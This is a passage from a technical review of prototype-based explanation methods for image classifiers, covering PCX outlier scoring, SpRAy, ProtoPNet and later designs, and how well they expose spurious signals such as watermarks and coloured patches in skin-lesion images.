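*D*² = (−0.3/0.1)² + (0.3/0.1)² = 9 + 9 = 18.

For this prototype, the log-likelihood is 2.77 − *D*²/2, which is 2.77 for a decision at the mean and −6.23 for the new one. Only about one in 8,000 decisions that follow the prototype would be as far from the mean, so any reasonable threshold would flag the new decision.

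Now suppose the model has a second prototype that accounts for a tenth of the class and has a mean of (0.3, 0.5) and the same standard deviations. This could happen because the training data contain more pictures of flamingos in open water, or because the user asked for two prototypes. The new decision is now at the mean of a prototype, so its squared distance to the nearest one is 0. Its log-likelihood rises to 0.47, and about one in nine of the decisions that follow the original prototype would score lower. The decision now counts as ordinary, even though the classifier, the picture and the relevances have not changed.

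The distance also depends on how features are correlated. Suppose the class has only the original prototype, but feather and water tend to replace each other, with a correlation of −0.8. The squared distance of the new decision is then 10 instead of 18, because using more water and less feather is a common variation. If the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of +0.8, the squared distance is 90. A decision can therefore be unusual because of its combination of features, even if each one is within its normal range.

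The calculation does not use the concepts' meanings. If the concept were "coloured patch" instead of "water" and the class were benign moles, a decision based mainly on the patch would look just as ordinary because of the second prototype.

### How well the score detects outliers

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether concept relevance gives better prototypes than activation. They took eight ImageNet classes from one family of animals, such as snakes or terriers, and fitted a single mixture with eight prototypes to all eight classes. They then checked whether the mixture's log-likelihood could separate new images of those classes from images of five other classes in the same family. They repeated this with seven random selections from each of seven families.

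The table gives the AUC for three standard networks, averaged over their layers. The AUC here is how often an image of an unfamiliar species looks more unusual than one of a familiar species, so guessing would give 50%.

| What the prototypes use | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance from LRP | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Average activation | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
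| Maximum activation | 54.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% |

Relevance was clearly better for this purpose, and also for matching new images of the eight familiar species to the right prototype. With VGG16, relevance gave the right match 56.4% of the time and maximum activation 27.5%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Part of the advantage may arise because relevance is calculated for a particular class, whereas activation is the same whichever class is considered.

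The difference was smaller in a test of how well the prototypes reflect what the classifier uses. Dreyer and colleagues switched off the nearest prototype's most important features one by one and measured how much the class score fell. With VGG16, the result was 12.2 for relevance and 11.9 for maximum activation (higher means a larger fall).

They also tested whether PCX could detect images that have nothing to do with the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution images. For example, they trained networks on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and then showed them rooms, landscapes and textures. They compared PCX with three established methods. Maximum softmax probability uses the network's confidence in its answer, the energy method combines its raw scores for all classes, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations are from those typical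 of a class. These are the average AUCs over the three networks and four sets of unrelated images:

| Training data | PCX | Softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 98.0% | 92.0% | 87.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 85.5% | 89.5% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet | 99.1% | 95.9% | 99.6% | 84.3% |

PCX did best on CUB-200, while the energy method did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of PCX's lead on CUB-200 comes from EfficientNet-B0, with which PCX averaged 97.1% and the energy method 70.8%. With the other two networks, PCX averaged 98.3% and 98.7%, and the energy method 95.4% and 96.0%.

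These experiments used only one prototype per class, so they don't show whether a mixture of several would help. They also concern images unlike anything in the training data, whereas an image of a cancer next to a coloured patch resembles some of that data.

### Unusual decisions and spurious ones

Two examples from Dreyer and colleagues show the difference between an unusual decision and a spurious one. In the first, a network correctly recognises an ostrich behind a fence, but PCX flags the decision because the fence contributed much more than it does in the nearest prototype. The warning is useful because fences have no meaningful connection to ostriches.

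The other example is the white wolf class, where many training images show wolves behind fences. When Dreyer and colleagues fitted eight prototypes to this class, one had high relevance for fences. A new picture of a white wolf behind a fence could match that prototype closely, and PCX would then treat the decision as ordinary. The network uses fences more often to identify white wolves than ostriches, but a fence is no better a reason for one answer than for the other.

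PCX can also flag decisions that seem reasonable. In another example, a network correctly labels a sleeping cat as a "tiger cat", but the score is low, partly because the cat's eyes are closed, so features for eyes contribute less than usual. The nearest prototype is a tiger. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains many mislabelled tigers, so the standard for a normal decision includes the labelling mistake.

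The clearest example of a spurious signal that scores as normal comes from ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of its training images have a grey watermark of Chinese characters across the whole picture. Dreyer and colleagues found that the watermark was the most relevant concept in the prototype for this class. A decision that relies on the watermark is therefore typical of how the network recognises cartons, and a warning system that flags only unusual decisions would miss it.

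The same class also contains pictures of cats sitting in cartons. With a single prototype, these decisions were a group of outliers with low log-likelihoods, and the researchers found that cat features were increasing the score for "carton". When they fitted eight prototypes, one of them represented the cat pictures. Whether PCX warns about a cat in a carton can therefore depend on how many prototypes the user chooses. Checking the network's confidence would not have flagged these pictures, because the network gave them a high probability of being cartons.

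Blurry pictures caused a similar problem in the "Windsor tie" class. ImageNet has many low-resolution images of ties, and the network learned to associate blur with the class. It classified a blurry picture from an unrelated collection as "Windsor tie". PCX did not identify the picture as out of distribution, because blur was highly relevant both to this decision and to one of the prototypes.

In this case, the log-likelihood was misleading because on its own it gave no reason to doubt the answer. The shared concepts, however, showed that the picture resembled the prototype in its blur rather than in anything to do with a tie.

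The coloured patches in the ISIC archive are likely to behave like the watermark. They are common in the benign images, so if a classifier uses them, at least one benign prototype will probably have high relevance for patches. If the classifier then called a cancer benign because of a patch, the decision would match that prototype and score as ordinary. Similarly, the deep k-nearest neighbours method would find benign neighbours for the cancer.

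### Inspecting the prototypes as well

Dreyer and colleagues are aware of this problem. They note that researchers usually look for spurious behaviour by studying outliers, and they recommend studying the prototypes too, which is how they found the watermark. They think that once people have examined the prototypes, PCX can validate new decisions automatically by assigning each one to a prototype.

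This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what the automatic score can be used for. A high log-likelihood means that a decision resembles others for the same class. It is evidence of a sound decision only if someone has already judged that way of deciding to be sound. If nobody noticed the watermark in the "carton" prototype, PCX would keep giving high scores to decisions based on it.

Inspecting prototypes is still far less work than inspecting decisions. Eight prototypes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would mean examining 8,000 prototypes, rather than more than a million training images. Dreyer and colleagues found many problems this way, including dogs that helped the network recognise tennis balls, buses in the class for railway passenger cars, and butterflies called leopard lacewings in the class for lacewings, which are a different kind of insect. For the class "pickelhaube",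 a spiked German helmet, one prototype showed soldiers whose heads had been cropped out, so the network was relying on their uniforms.

These examples show that the method can lead experts to real problems, but not how many problems they would miss. The evidence that the network relies on the watermark or the cats comes from relevance scores, so it is less direct than the evidence for the copyright tag in the horse pictures, which comes from editing the pictures.

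PCX's developers note that its covariance estimates become unstable when there are few examples. With 512 features, the covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, while CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species. A simpler version of PCX that ignores covariance and measures ordinary distance to the prototype did almost as well on CUB-200, with an average AUC of 97.1%, so it may be a sensible choice for small datasets.

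Another limitation is that users have to choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes made it easier to detect outliers and to match images to the right species, but the prototypes varied more when the researchers refitted them on different parts of the data. The example of the cats in cartons suggests trying several numbers, since a group may be easier to notice as outliers in one fit and as a prototype in another.

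Finally, it is unclear which internal features people can interpret best. Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as one concept, but Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things and that several neurons can respond to the same thing. If a channel responded to both coloured patches and pale skin, a doctor could not tell from its high relevance which of the two the classifier had used. Pahde and colleagues therefore prefer to represent a concept as a direction in latent space, which can combine many neurons. They also recommend that model developers and medical experts judge together whether an unusual decision or concept reflects a real artefact.

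### Newer applications and tests

Researchers at the institute that developed PCX extended it beyond classification in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026). They applied it to a network that finds cars in drone images of floods. The four prototypes they fitted corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The features came from one of the network's first layers, which may be why three of the four groups differ mainly by colour.

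The blurry prototype covered 11% of the training examples, and its pattern of feature use was almost the opposite of the average for cars (cosine similarity −0.98). Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when PCX assigns a new detection to this prototype. This applies the advice to inspect prototypes, since a match with a known prototype can now be a reason for doubt.

They also give one example of a mistake that PCX caught. The network had identified a roof window as a white car, and PCX flagged the detection because a concept for the side windows of white vehicles contributed more than usual. The network made many mistakes on cars, with an F1 score of 0.571 out of 1, but Heydari and colleagues do not report how many of them PCX flagged or how often it flagged correct detections.

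The evidence about SpRAy is more systematic. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on classifiers trained with known spurious signals in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They work at the Technical University of Berlin, as did several of SpRAy's developers. Their version, like PCX, used relevances from layers inside the network, so the results are also evidence about whether different ways of deciding form separate groups there.

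Most of Delzer and Bender's datasets had 1,000 images. In one version of each, the signal matched the label in 98% of the images, which left only 10 exceptions in each class. In a version of the smiling task, for example, most smiling faces had a bold watermark and most other faces had a faint one. SpRAy was meant to separate the exceptions from the rest. The table shows what share of the images it grouped as exceptions really were exceptions, for the versions in which they obtained usable groups in both classes.

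| Task | Spurious signal | Correctly grouped exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82% to 100% |
| Breast cancer in tissue samples | Colour tint from the hospital's equipment | 82% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% and 76% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable groups |

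SpRAy was reliable only for the simplest signal. Even for that signal, Delzer and Bender had to try many settings and usually had to draw the groups by hand on a two-dimensional map of the decisions, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable results. They also knew which signal they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

They did not test PCX, but its mixture model also clusters automatically. Their results suggest that a rare way of deciding may not get its own prototype even if PCX fits more of them. PCX might still catch such decisions by flagging them as outliers. The test was also harsher than the ISIC archive would be, because thousands of images there have patches and thousands do not.

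Some of SpRAy's failures were informative. In the tissue samples, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture instead of by the tint. In the blond hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender had not planned either signal, and they counted these groups as failures because the groups did not match the labels they were testing. But the black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it would have been worth finding in an audit of the classifier.

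## Classifiers built to decide by resemblance to stored prototypes

A part-prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with stored prototypes, unlike SpRAy and PCX, which analyse a network after training and play no part in its answers. In this section, a prototype is usually a vector that represents part of a training image, such as the head of a sparrow.

### The case for building the comparison in

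Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known of these networks, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet reaches its answer by adding up similarity scores, and users see those same scores. They point out that examples can also be found for an ordinary network, by searching for whatever most strongly activates one of its channels. Those examples take no part in the computation, however, so an explanation based on them may not match how the network reached its answer.

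Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, generalised the argument in 2019. According to *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), she opposes post hoc methods because their explanations can be misleading and unreliable, and recommends models that are explainable by design.

This is a good argument for the premise that the reported similarities account for the decision, since an explanation that is part of the computation can't be wrong about it. But the guarantee covers only the arithmetic ProtoPNet does on the vectors it compares, which still come from the layers of an ordinary network.

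### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet begins with the feature-extracting layers of a standard network such as VGG16, followed by two small extra layers. These turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each describing one region of the image. (Researchers usually call these regions "patches", but they have nothing to do with the coloured patches in the ISIC archive.)

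Each prototype *p* is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, so their classifier for 200 bird species had 2,000. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance *d*² to each of the 49 vectors in the grid and converts it to a similarity:

*s* = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.21, and similarity falls towards 0 as distance grows. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, a step called max-pooling. The result measures how strongly the prototype's part appears anywhere in the image.

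The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has just one prototype per class, a smooth border for "benign" and a ragged border for "malignant". In a new image, the closest region to the benign prototype has a squared distance of 0.1, and the closest to the malignant one has a squared distance of 2. The similarities are

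- benign: log(1.1 / 0.1001) ≈ 2.40
- malignant: log(3 / 2.0001) ≈ 0.41

and the class scores are

- benign: 1 × 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 2.19
- malignant: 1 × 0.41 − 0.5 × 2.40 ≈ −0.79

The softmax gives "benign" a probability of 95%. The logarithm makes very close matches count most. Halving the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 0.65 to the similarity, while halving it from 2 to 1 adds only 0.29.

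A user sees this calculation as a table in which each row shows a prototype, the region of the new image that matched it best, and the points it contributed. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of the bird's head and 4.392 to one of its wing.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training requires only the class labels, so nobody has to mark heads or wings. It has three stages, which can be repeated.

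In the first stage, the class weights stay fixed while training adjusts the prototypes and the layers that produce the grid. The aim is to minimise the usual classification loss plus two further costs, each multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses:

- Cluster cost = (1/*n*) Σ min *d*², where the minimum is over all regions of a training image and all prototypes of its own class
- Separation cost = −(1/*n*) Σ min *d*², where the minimum is over all regions of the image and all prototypes of other classes

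Both sums run over the *n* training images. If the lesion in the example above were a benign training image, it would contribute 0.1 to the cluster sum and −2 to the separation sum. Minimising the cluster cost pulls at least one region of each image towards a prototype of the right class, while minimising the separation cost pushes all the image's regions away from the prototypes of other classes.

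In the second stage, projection, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest region in any training image of the same class. Before this step, a prototype might be a vector that no real image produces, so any picture shown for it would only approximate it. Afterwards, the distance between the prototype and the pictured region is zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that moving the prototypes slightly cannot change a correct answer if the winning class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is at least 13.9 points, even if the prototypes barely move, so the theorem covers only very confident predictions. Leads of this size are possible, since two prototypes contributed almost 11 points in the woodpecker example.

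The last stage adjusts only the class weights. The prototypes and the latent space stay fixed, so each prototype still matches its training image exactly. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards 0, because Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this bird is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow". With those weights at 0, the scores in the lesion example become 2.40 and 0.41, and the probability of "benign" falls to 88%.

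### What a confounded prototype would look like

Nothing in this procedure prevents a prototype from representing a spurious signal. The separation cost may even encourage this, because it favours prototypes that resemble something in their own class and nothing in the others. The coloured patches in the ISIC archive fit that description exactly.

ProtoPNet's automatic pruning would not remove a coloured-patch prototype. It removes prototypes whose nearest training regions come from several classes, because Chen and colleagues found that these prototypes usually show background. The regions nearest to a coloured-patch prototype would all come from benign images.

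Suppose the benign prototype shows a coloured patch, and a doctor submits an image of a cancer with a patch beside it. The patch is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the benign prototype, and the cancer's ragged border is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the malignant one. With the final weights, "benign" gets 2.40 points and "malignant" 1.10, so the classifier calls the cancer benign with a probability of 79%. If the image had no patch, and its closest region to the benign prototype were at a squared distance of 2, "benign" would get only 0.41 points and the classifier would answer "malignant".

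On the scoring sheet, the row for "benign" would show a box around the coloured patch in the new image, next to a training image with a similar patch. A doctor who knows that the patch is not part of the lesion could see from this one decision that something is wrong. PCX would probably score the decision as ordinary. Developers could also look through the prototypes before anyone used the classifier, which would be only 20 pictures for two classes with ten prototypes each.

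The display can still mislead. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the rectangle therefore covers at least the area of a 50 × 50 square, even if the feature that produced the match is much smaller. If the coloured patch touches the mole, the rectangle may include both, and the doctor may attribute the match to the mole.

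Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that enlarging the grid is accurate only if each vector describes just the part of the image at its own position. The layers of a deep network, however, combine information from a wider area. They instead trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, as LRP does. Even when the box is in the right place, the similarity a person sees between the two regions may differ from the one the network's score is based on.

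### PIP-Net, ProtoViT and ProtoPNeXt

ProtoPool (2022), a later design, keeps ProtoPNet's vectors and projection but lets classes share prototypes, so it needs far fewer of them. Schlinge and colleagues used 205 for the 200 bird species, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000.

PIP-Net (2023) uses each channel of its last feature layer as a prototype and has no prototype vectors. A channel's value at a location shows how strongly that prototype is present there. A softmax makes the values at each location add up to 1, which pushes each region towards a single prototype. The network then multiplies each channel's highest value by the class weights, which can't be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class.

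PIP-Net's training begins without class labels. Software makes two altered copies of an image, for example with different colours, and the network learns to assign matching regions of the copies to the same prototype. This is meant to produce prototypes that correspond to recognisable parts of objects. Another term in the loss makes the network use every prototype at least some of the time. The network then learns which prototypes belong to which classes.

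PIP-Net has no vectors to replace, so it has no projection. It illustrates each prototype with the image regions that most strongly activate the corresponding channel. This is close to the practice Chen and colleagues criticised in post hoc methods, although PIP-Net's channels do determine the class scores directly.

ProtoViT (2024) applies ProtoPNet's approach to vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into small squares and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) write in *ProtoQuant* that ProtoViT's prototypes still correspond to regions of training images. But the exchange of information between squares makes it harder to say which part of the image a matching vector describes.

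ProtoPNeXt is a software framework for building and comparing prototype networks, so whether a prototype comes from a real training image depends on the particular network.

### Prototypes that collapse onto the same region

ProtoPNet's training objective does not require the ten prototypes of a class to differ. The cluster cost is low as long as each image has one region close to one of them. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem, prototype collapse, in which several prototypes of a class converge on the same distinctive region, such as a bird's head, rather than covering the rest of the bird.

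Collapse is a problem for a prototype check because it can make one piece of evidence look like several. If five benign prototypes all match the same coloured patch with a similarity of 2.40, they add 12 points to the score, and the scoring sheet shows five good matches even though the patch is the only evidence.

Jia and colleagues attribute the problem to neural collapse, a pattern researchers have observed late in training, in which a network's internal vectors for images of the same class move towards their average. If all the regions of a class had the same vector, every prototype of the class would converge on it too. They call this a "geometric inevitability", which seems too strong. If it were inevitable, a bird's head and wing would have the same vector, yet ProtoPNet's prototypes for the woodpecker distinguish the two. Neural collapse may be better understood as a tendency that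 training does nothing to counteract.

Prototypes can also coincide in text classifiers. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) compares a whole text with 1,000 prototypes and links each prototype to the nearest training text. When each training text pulled more prototypes towards itself during training, several prototypes landed on the same text more often, and accuracy rose slightly. A classifier can be accurate without varied prototypes, so training is unlikely to produce them unless the objective rewards variety.

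Jia and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), forces the prototypes of a class to be at right angles to one another in latent space, so no two can be the same vector. Each prototype *u* is a vector of length 1, and its match with a region vector *f* is (*u* · *f*)².

They can still match the same place. Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a bird's head has the vector (3, 4), and its wing has the vector (1, 2). The prototypes' matches are 9 and 16 with the head, and 1 and 4 with the wing, so both match the head best. AMP therefore also penalises prototypes that respond to overlapping areas. It also learns an importance for each prototype, which can fall to zero. Most bird images ended up using three of the ten prototypes.

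To test the remedy, Jia and colleagues measured consistency, which is how reliably a prototype marks the same body part in different photographs. On birds, full AMP had a consistency of 76.8 and an accuracy of 88.4%. Removing the right-angle constraint lowered consistency to 65.0 and accuracy to 85.2%. Removing only the overlap penalty lowered them much less, to 74.6 and 88.1%.

In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) assign five channels to each class in advance, so the prototypes never move. As in PIP-Net, the values of all channels at one location add up to 1, so two prototypes cannot both score above 0.5 there.

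OPAL also rewards an image for matching all five of its class's prototypes. It puts each channel's highest value into a vector and compares that vector with a fixed target for each class. The target has equal values for the class's own five channels and zeros elsewhere. The cosine similarity to the target is 1 if the evidence is spread evenly over the five channels, but 1/√5, or about 0.45, if it is all in one of them. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between channels, the prototypes became more redundant.

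Both remedies omit the step that turns each prototype into a copy of a real training region. AMP looks up the training region that responds most strongly to each direction, and OPAL shows the regions where each channel peaked, but neither classifies a new image by comparing it with those regions. The table shows which designs do make that comparison.

| Network | What a prototype is | Is it a real training region? |
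|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | A vector belonging to one class | Yes |
| ProtoPool | A vector that classes can share | Yes |
| ProtoViT | Vectors from a vision transformer | Yes |
| PIP-Net | A channel of the network | No |
| ProtoQuant | A learned vector close to many similar regions | Not necessarily |
| AMP | A direction in latent space | No |
| OPAL | A channel assigned to a class in advance | No |

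Janusz and colleagues count their network, ProtoQuant, among those with grounded prototypes. Training pulls each prototype towards its nearest region vectors, so the prototype should end up among real examples. But without projection, a prototype need not equal any of those examples, and the picture beside it shows only a neighbour.

### Accuracy and explanation quality

Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the corresponding ordinary network. In newer comparisons, several later designs appear more accurate than ProtoPNet, but the figures depend heavily on the set-up.

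Schlinge and colleagues trained three of the networks with the same standard feature extractor, ResNet-50. They split NICO, a collection of animal photographs, so that the test images had different backgrounds from the training images.

| Accuracy | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Cars | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Animals (NICO) | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |

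PIP-Net also did best on most measures of explanation quality. Its prototypes responded to clearly separate parts of the image, and their locations changed least when software added noise, blur and small colour shifts. ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped much more, and Schlinge and colleagues think these prototypes mostly represent general shapes and colours.

PIP-Net compares less well on background. ProtoPNet's prototypes covered less of it than those of the other two networks. Schlinge and colleagues suggest this is because many classes have similar backgrounds, which makes background a natural choice for a shared prototype. Someone looking for spurious signals might therefore prefer ProtoPNet's class-specific prototypes despite its lower scores on other measures.

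Pruning ProtoPNet reduced its accuracy on birds from 70.2% to 69.1%. The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, but Schlinge and colleagues take it as a sign that the removed prototypes still contributed to decisions.

The networks also differ in how much a user would have to read. For an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had similarity scores at least a tenth as high as the top score, compared with 68 prototypes in PIP-Net. However, most of the class weights were close to zero. The share of non-zero weights implies that about 14 prototypes affected the score of an average class in either network, which is a manageable number to check. ProtoPNet had about one negative weight for every four positive ones, so a user who looked only at good matches would miss some of the calculation.

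Carretero and colleagues compared nine interpretable networks on five datasets, using ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent feature extractor, as the ordinary network. OPAL was the most accurate of the nine on every dataset except cars. These are some of the results:

| Accuracy | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
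| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

The best of these networks seem to come close to ordinary ones in accuracy, but it is less safe to conclude that they are more accurate. In its own paper, OPAL appears more interpretable and more accurate than the ordinary network, but Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% accuracy on birds for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is higher than OPAL's. Both papers give PIP-Net 84.3%, so PIP-Net either gains 0.1 points over an ordinary network or loses 4.1, depending on how well the ordinary one was trained.

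Pre-training matters at least as much as the design. With ResNet-50, ProtoPNet classified 70.2% of birds correctly in the study by Schlinge and colleagues and 84.0% in the study by Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues used larger images and a network pre-trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs.

For a long time, part-prototype networks also struggled with large datasets. ProtoQuant now reaches 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary network it builds on. It leaves the feature extractor unchanged and trains only the prototypes and class weights, which nearly halves the training time.

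Scores for explanation quality depend just as much on the set-up. Janusz and colleagues compare purity, which measures how consistently a prototype corresponds to a single human-labelled body part. On birds, PIP-Net scored 0.93 out of 1 and ProtoPNet scored 0.46. But the original PIP-Net uses a 28 × 28 grid, so its image regions are much smaller. With a 7 × 7 grid and most of the feature extractor frozen, its purity was only 0.34.

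Jia and colleagues report consistency scores for cars as well as birds, and AMP again ranks first. Carretero and colleagues point out that only the bird dataset has labelled parts, so it is unclear what the scores for cars measure.

Another test checks whether small changes to an image change which prototypes respond to it. Janusz and colleagues report that such changes reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds from 76.4% to 68.2%, and ProtoViT's from 85.4% to 82.8%. ProtoQuant's accuracy with a vision transformer fell only from 85.2% to 84.9%. If a minor edit can change which prototypes respond, a user should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single image.

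### Failure on chest X-rays

Most of these results come from photographs that show one clearly visible object. Medical images can be much harder. Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on CheXpert, a collection of 223,414 chest X-rays with 14 possible labels, using the original developers' code and default settings. They tested both on 668 other X-rays.

ProtoPNet had an average AUC of 0.502, almost exactly what guessing would give. PIP-Net produced no meaningful predictions for 12 of the 14 labels, including pneumonia and fractures. On the other two, it reached an AUC of 0.837 for "no finding" and 0.613 for "support devices", such as tubes, but it detected fewer than a quarter of the images with devices. An ordinary network had an average AUC of 0.911 over all 14 labels.

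Wienholt and colleagues suggest several explanations but have not tested them. An X-ray can show several conditions at once, but the default training treats classes as competitors. ProtoPNet's separation cost, for instance, penalises a region for resembling a prototype of one condition when the image also has another. Some findings, such as an enlarged heart, depend on a large part of the image and may not fit into one best-matching region. PIP-Net's training also repeatedly shrinks small weights to zero, which may have disconnected the rarer labels from all prototypes.

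Schlinge and colleagues provide some support for the first explanation. They adapted the training loss for images with several labels and tested the networks on 49 visible attributes of animals, where PIP-Net reached an F1 score of 0.945 and ProtoPNet 0.917. This task is easier because every animal of a species has the same attributes, but the results show that the designs can handle several labels at once. The X-ray results are therefore better evidence against the default settings than against prototypes in medicine generally.

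Wienholt and colleagues' own network, MedicalPatchNet, has a built-in explanation but uses no prototypes. It cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each one separately, and averages the results. The score of a square can therefore depend only on what is inside it, which ProtoPNet's boxes do not guarantee. Its average AUC was 0.902, close to the ordinary network's.

In one X-ray that the network wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, the highest-scoring squares followed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. The squares show where the evidence came from, but users have no training example to compare them with, so they have to recognise the tube themselves.

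## Whether what the model treats as similar looks similar to a person

In this section, a prototype is again a stored vector that usually comes from part of a training image. A part-prototype network's scoring sheet shows the arithmetic accurately. Each score measures the distance between two vectors, but a doctor reading the sheet sees two patches of skin side by side. The doctor will naturally assume that whatever makes the patches look alike also brought the vectors close together.

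Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, restated this assumption as a condition they could test on ProtoPNet: the network gives two image regions a high similarity if and only if they look similar to a human. They argue that pointing out a resemblance explains something only when both sides judge similarity on the same basis. If a birdwatcher says that one beak is like another, a listener can look and see what they mean. If ProtoPNet's similarity scores have a different basis from the user's judgement, the user would have to interpret the latent vectors.

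The condition can fail in two ways. The network may rate two regions as very similar when a person sees no resemblance, so the match explains nothing. Or it may give a low similarity to regions that a person can hardly tell apart, in which case it is using something the person can't see.

Even if the regions a network treats as similar also look similar to a person, that would not be quite enough for a prototype check, because the reasons for the match could be different for the person and the network.

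### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for matches that make no sense to a person. They trained ProtoPNets on the CUB-200 bird photographs and chose test images that the networks classified correctly. In each image they picked a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then altered the image to lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

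In one example, the network afterwards matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had originally given the head. It still named the species correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified images and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They counted an image as a success if at least one prototype moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the images with ResNet-18 as the feature extractor and on 93.0% with ResNet-34.

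Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose one coordinate of a latent vector is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel moves by 8/255, or about 0.03, in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by about 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why ordinary camera noise rarely has as large an effect as carefully chosen noise.

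The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images that contain this kind of noise. It made the prototypes harder to move but greatly reduced accuracy:

| Feature extractor | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images with a moved prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
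| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Few developers would give up about 20 percentage points of accuracy for this, especially since the noise still works on around three in ten images.

### Recognising birds by parts of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, left the images alone and changed the prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, the part-prototype network for vision transformers, to recognise the 200 bird species. Then they replaced every prototype with the closest match they could find in a collection of car photographs, and trained the network a little further so that it could adjust. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that do not appear in the original data. These are the resulting accuracies on birds:

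| Feature extractor | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The smallest network, DeiT-Tiny, lost 6.7 points with car prototypes, but CaiT-XXS-24 lost only 1.5. For CaiT-XXS-24, parts of cars were as useful as parts of unfamiliar birds.

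A prototype can serve as a reference point without resembling anything in the image. Suppose regions from two bird species have the latent vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the only prototype is a car headlight with the vector (0, 1). Their cosine similarities to the headlight are 0 and 0.6. The final layer can use these two numbers to distinguish the species, even though neither bird looks like a headlight.

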